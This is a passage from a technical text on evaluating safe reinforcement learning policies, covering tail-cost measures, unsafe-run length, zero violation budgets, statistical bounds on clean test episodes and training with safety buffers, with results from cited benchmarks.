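Measuring a finished policy requires no derivative, so the difficulties with threshold costs don't apply. An engineer can run the policy and count the steps where the margin m is below δ, and should judge the policy's safety by this count, whatever cost it was trained on. Smooth steps, clearance costs and barriers give different values for the same episode, and a low value of one doesn't guarantee a low count. In the earlier comparison of three routes, for example, the softplus cost was lowest on a route with ten unsafe steps.

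The count should also come from new episodes, with the policy held fixed. During training, the policy changes between batches and usually acts with added noise, which the engineer may switch off for deployment. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, found that several algorithms performed differently in training and evaluation. For multiplier methods that use a replay buffer, both the reward and how well the policy met its constraints could differ between the two.

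### Four counts for the same budget

The average alone can't distinguish the three robots from the section on episode costs, which all have 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Three other counts can:

| Robot | Mean cost | Episodes with a violation | Worst-decile cost | Longest unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the zone in every episode | 25 | 100% | 25 | 25 steps |
| Spends one episode in 40 inside the zone | 25 | 2.5% | 250 | 1,000 steps |
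| Has an independent 2.5% risk at each step | 25 | nearly 100% | 34 | usually 1 or 2 steps |

The worst-decile cost is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. It matters most when damage builds up within an episode. The share of episodes with a violation matters most when a single unsafe step can cause harm. The longest run of unsafe steps matters for hazards such as heat.

### The worst tenth of episodes

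Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst-decile cost of five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes without action noise and called it tail-safe if its worst-decile cost was within the budget of 25. They tested all five algorithms on PointGoal1, with three or four training runs each:

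| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

On PointGoal2 and PointButton1, where only some of the algorithms were tested, worst-decile costs were between 246 and 455. Across all three tasks, worst-decile costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

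Only CPO on PointGoal1 was safe on average but unsafe in the tail. About three quarters of its unsafe steps came from the worst tenth of episodes, and its return was low. All the other results in this comparison exceeded the budget on average too, so the usual mean would have been enough to identify them as unsafe. Short training may explain part of the excess. Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps, while Belouadah and colleagues trained for ten million and found PPO-Lagrangian within budget on PointGoal.

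They then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on PointGoal1, and repeated two of them on PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating pursues reward only in states from which a critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, much as RESPO does.
- Budget as state tells the policy how much of its budget is left, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is spent.
- A tail-driven multiplier responds to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
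- A quantile critic predicts a range of future costs for each action, and the policy pays for the worst of them.

All four failed in the same way across 38 training runs. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the worst-decile cost stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so that penalizing them also discourages the task.

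OQ-SAC combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours promising actions. On speed-limited walkers, it was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it had no unsafe steps and a return of 2,868, whereas SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-decile cost of 597. But OQ-SAC was not tail-safe on any of four navigation tasks. On PointPush1 its mean cost was 20 and its worst-decile cost was 204. Because the worst-decile cost was about ten times the mean, nearly all the unsafe steps came from the worst tenth of episodes.

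Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's test episodes stayed within budget, and their median return was 2,931. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost no return, and on PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return.

Part of this explanation follows from the definition of tail safety. If the ten worst episodes out of 100 have an average cost of at most 25, the least costly of those ten has a cost of at most 25, so at least 91 episodes are within budget. Because tail safety already requires most episodes to be safe, the frequency of safe episodes can't explain why training achieves tail safety on one task and not another.

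The evidence for a cause is also weak. The tasks with a controlled tail all involved walking and the others all involved navigation, so other differences between the two could be responsible. To vary the difficulty within one task, OQ-SAC was trained on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-decile cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. But with two hazards, the robot earned no return and had a worst-decile cost of 116, although 94% of its episodes were within budget. This test used a single random seed, and no setting was tail-safe. Most of the other results used three seeds, but the 38 runs with stricter constraints used one each.

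### How long violations last

Eckel and colleagues propose a measure of unsafe runs, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), that can distinguish algorithms with the same total cost. They calculate it for each third of training, using only the worst tenth of batches. On the hardest version of their circle task, they compared CPO with WCSAC, a variant of SAC-Lagrangian that limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. Both were unsafe on 11% of training steps, but in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so these values correspond to unsafe runs of about 10 and 25 steps. The calculation even favoured WCSAC, because its batches contained one episode each, while CPO's value is the largest of ten.

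The finished policies ranked in the opposite order. CPO's averaged 8.3 unsafe steps per episode, above the budget of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01 and earned a higher return. EMCC measures how safely an algorithm explores, so judging a finished policy requires finding the longest unsafe run in its test episodes.

A low EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, 0.19, because it took a short route through the unsafe region, but its final policy still spent nine steps there in every episode.

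### A budget of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget makes no sense if any violation is catastrophic. They also object that researchers end up tuning a positive budget to make training work, which is unnecessary when the budget is zero. In their experience, the cost needed for learning to progress ranges from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on speed-limit tasks.

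Standard methods handle a zero budget poorly. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can only rise. CPO devotes whole updates to cutting cost while the policy is over budget. Wagner and colleagues show why this is a problem with an example in which one decision can lead to a second, where one action is unsafe and the other earns a reward. The best policy goes to the second decision and picks the safe action. CPO reduces the risk partly by avoiding the second decision, and they prove that its policy never becomes more likely to go there.

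Their alternative, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimization (SB-TRPO), requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest available cost reduction. It calculates one step Δ_r that raises reward fastest and another, Δ_c, that lowers cost fastest, then combines them:

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c.$$

The weight μ is the smallest that gives the required reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise the expected cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 0.75 × 4 = 3, so μ is 5/6. With β = 1, the update would be the cost step alone. SB-TRPO uses score-function gradients, so it can train directly on an indicator.

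Wagner and colleagues prove that with β below 1, exact updates and finitely many states and actions, the policies approach the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward possible at that cost. They then trained SB-TRPO and ten or so other methods for 20 million steps with a budget of zero, using five seeds. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the return:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
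|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 8.7 |
| PointGoal | 68%, 2.4 | 86%, −1.5 | 47%, 2.8 |
| CarGoal | 66%, 2.1 | 82%, −0.89 | 45%, 2.6 |
| Hopper | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 890 |
| Swimmer | 98%, 49 | 99%, −3.8 | 57%, 40 |

SB-TRPO usually offers a better compromise than these two methods, but it doesn't meet a zero budget. On PointGoal, about a third of its episodes contained a violation, and its mean cost was 18. Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment. Their figures come from the last 50 training episodes, when the policies still acted with Gaussian noise, so a test without noise could give different results.

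Four of the other methods were also retrained with a budget of 15. On Swimmer, CPO's share of episodes without violations fell from 99% to 0.1%, so almost every episode included some of the violations the budget allowed. Results on the harder PointGoal task give less support to a zero budget. C-TRPO with a budget of 15 completed 66% of episodes there without violations, close to SB-TRPO's 68%, although it earned somewhat less reward in those episodes.

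### Staying safe by doing nothing

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) found a risk in strict limits that a count of violations alone would not reveal. Their benchmark uses tasks in the video game Doom, which the agent sees in first person. In the version with hard constraints, a violation either ends the episode or causes a severe setback, such as losing every item collected so far.

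In a task where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 18.09, while PPO-Lagrangian and a version of PPO with a fixed penalty on cost earned 0.01 each. PPO-Lagrangian also earned almost nothing in the tasks that involved carrying weapons, firing rockets or detonating barrels. The exception was a descent into a cave, where it learned to climb down without falling and earned 194, compared with 38 for PPO, whose episodes ended after its first leap. In the weapons task, PPO with the fixed penalty avoided total inactivity and earned 5.19 with a cost of only 0.03.

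These results don't isolate the effect of a zero budget, because the game also punished violations more severely, but they show that agents can learn to avoid a task when exploring it is penalized too heavily. Tomilin and colleagues suggest lowering the budget to zero gradually, but didn't test this.

A safety score should therefore reflect whether the policy does its job. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds the cost limit. Wagner and colleagues report *safe reward*, the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. By contrast, *SteinGate* (2026) averages the return only over episodes within the cost limit and reports the share of such episodes separately. If the limit is zero, 7% of episodes are safe, and each safe episode earns 10, the *SteinGate* average is 10 and the safe reward is 0.7.

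Whether the violation budget should be zero depends on the harm. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where one violation is catastrophic, such as a car crash, and soft limits for preferences or recoverable errors, such as slight speeding. It also suggests using soft penalties in training and a hard filter on actions at deployment. This fits the evidence here, since training with a zero budget did not guarantee safe or useful behaviour.

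### How many clean episodes are enough

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt. If the true probability of a violation in an episode is p, then n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives upper bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. It takes 59 clean episodes to show with 95% confidence that violations occur in at most 5% of episodes, 299 for a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

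Each violation raises the number of episodes required. GS and colleagues calculate this number with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of episodes. Showing with 90% confidence that the violation rate is at most 5% takes 45 episodes with no violations, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

Observing no violations limits the expected count less tightly than the probability of a violation, because a rare violation could last a whole episode. After 100 violation-free episodes of 1,000 steps, the probability of a violation in an episode could still be as high as 2.95% at 95% confidence, which allows an expected cost of up to 29.5 per episode. Ruling out an expected cost above 25 at the same confidence, without further assumptions, would take 119 violation-free episodes.

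The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent. A thousand clean steps in one episode still count as one trial, and *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots may share a setup or an operator. Trials in simulation can be dependent too. The quadrotor policy with no collisions in 10,240 scenarios would have a bound of 0.03% if the scenarios were independent, but they shared only 64 obstacle layouts.

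Choosing a policy by its test record also invalidates the bound. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies for 59 episodes each, and every policy has a 5% chance of a violation per episode. The chance that at least one policy finishes with no violations is about 63%. The engineer therefore needs to test the chosen policy on new episodes.

The bound covers only the tested conditions. GS and colleagues repeat their tests at different levels of sensor and actuator noise to find where a policy remains reliable.

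### Training with a buffer

One way to get more clean episodes is to train with a larger threshold than the one used in the test. During training, a step counts as unsafe if m is below δ + b, where δ is the test threshold and b is the buffer. In the one-step example with σ = 0.2, a policy that just meets a 5% limit in training violates the test threshold 1.6% of the time with a buffer of 10 centimetres and 0.4% of the time with a buffer of 20 centimetres.

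A buffer also gives sampling methods more violations to learn from. In the same example, with an aim of 1.1 metres, a 20-centimetre buffer raises the expected number of violations from 1.35 to about 23 per 1,000 samples. However, the buffer adds no slope for pathwise methods.

Imitation learning shows why training exactly to the limit is risky. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) set the limits on a robot's position at the extremes of its training data, so every demonstration was within them. A policy trained on these data still stayed within the limits on only 84% of steps when lifting a pot and 20% when placing a shoe. The paper attributes this to errors in learning and sampling, and to situations that differed from the data. It concludes that safe data aren't enough and that something must enforce the limits at every step. The policy crossed the limits too often for a small buffer to have replaced such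 enforcement.

A buffer that is too large reduces reward, as it did when He and colleagues tripled the safety margin, or makes the task impossible. For example, a robot trained to keep 30 centimetres away from obstacles can't pass through a gap half a metre wide.

Engineers can also leave a buffer by training with a smaller budget than the one they test against. Tetteh and Fleming trained with budgets of 10 and 5 and tested against 25. This produced tail-safe SAC-Lagrangian policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with returns of 1,693 and 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. Each result used one seed. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) derives the same trade-off in theory: a larger buffer reduces violations but also lowers reward. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement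 Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) instead adds an incentive to stay within the limit before the policy reaches it.

Of the two buffers, a larger threshold helps when the robot cuts slightly into the zone, and a lower budget helps when it enters too often or stays too long. To choose between them, an engineer can record the smallest margin and the number of unsafe steps in each trial episode. After retraining, the policy needs a new test at the original δ, on episodes not used to choose the buffer.
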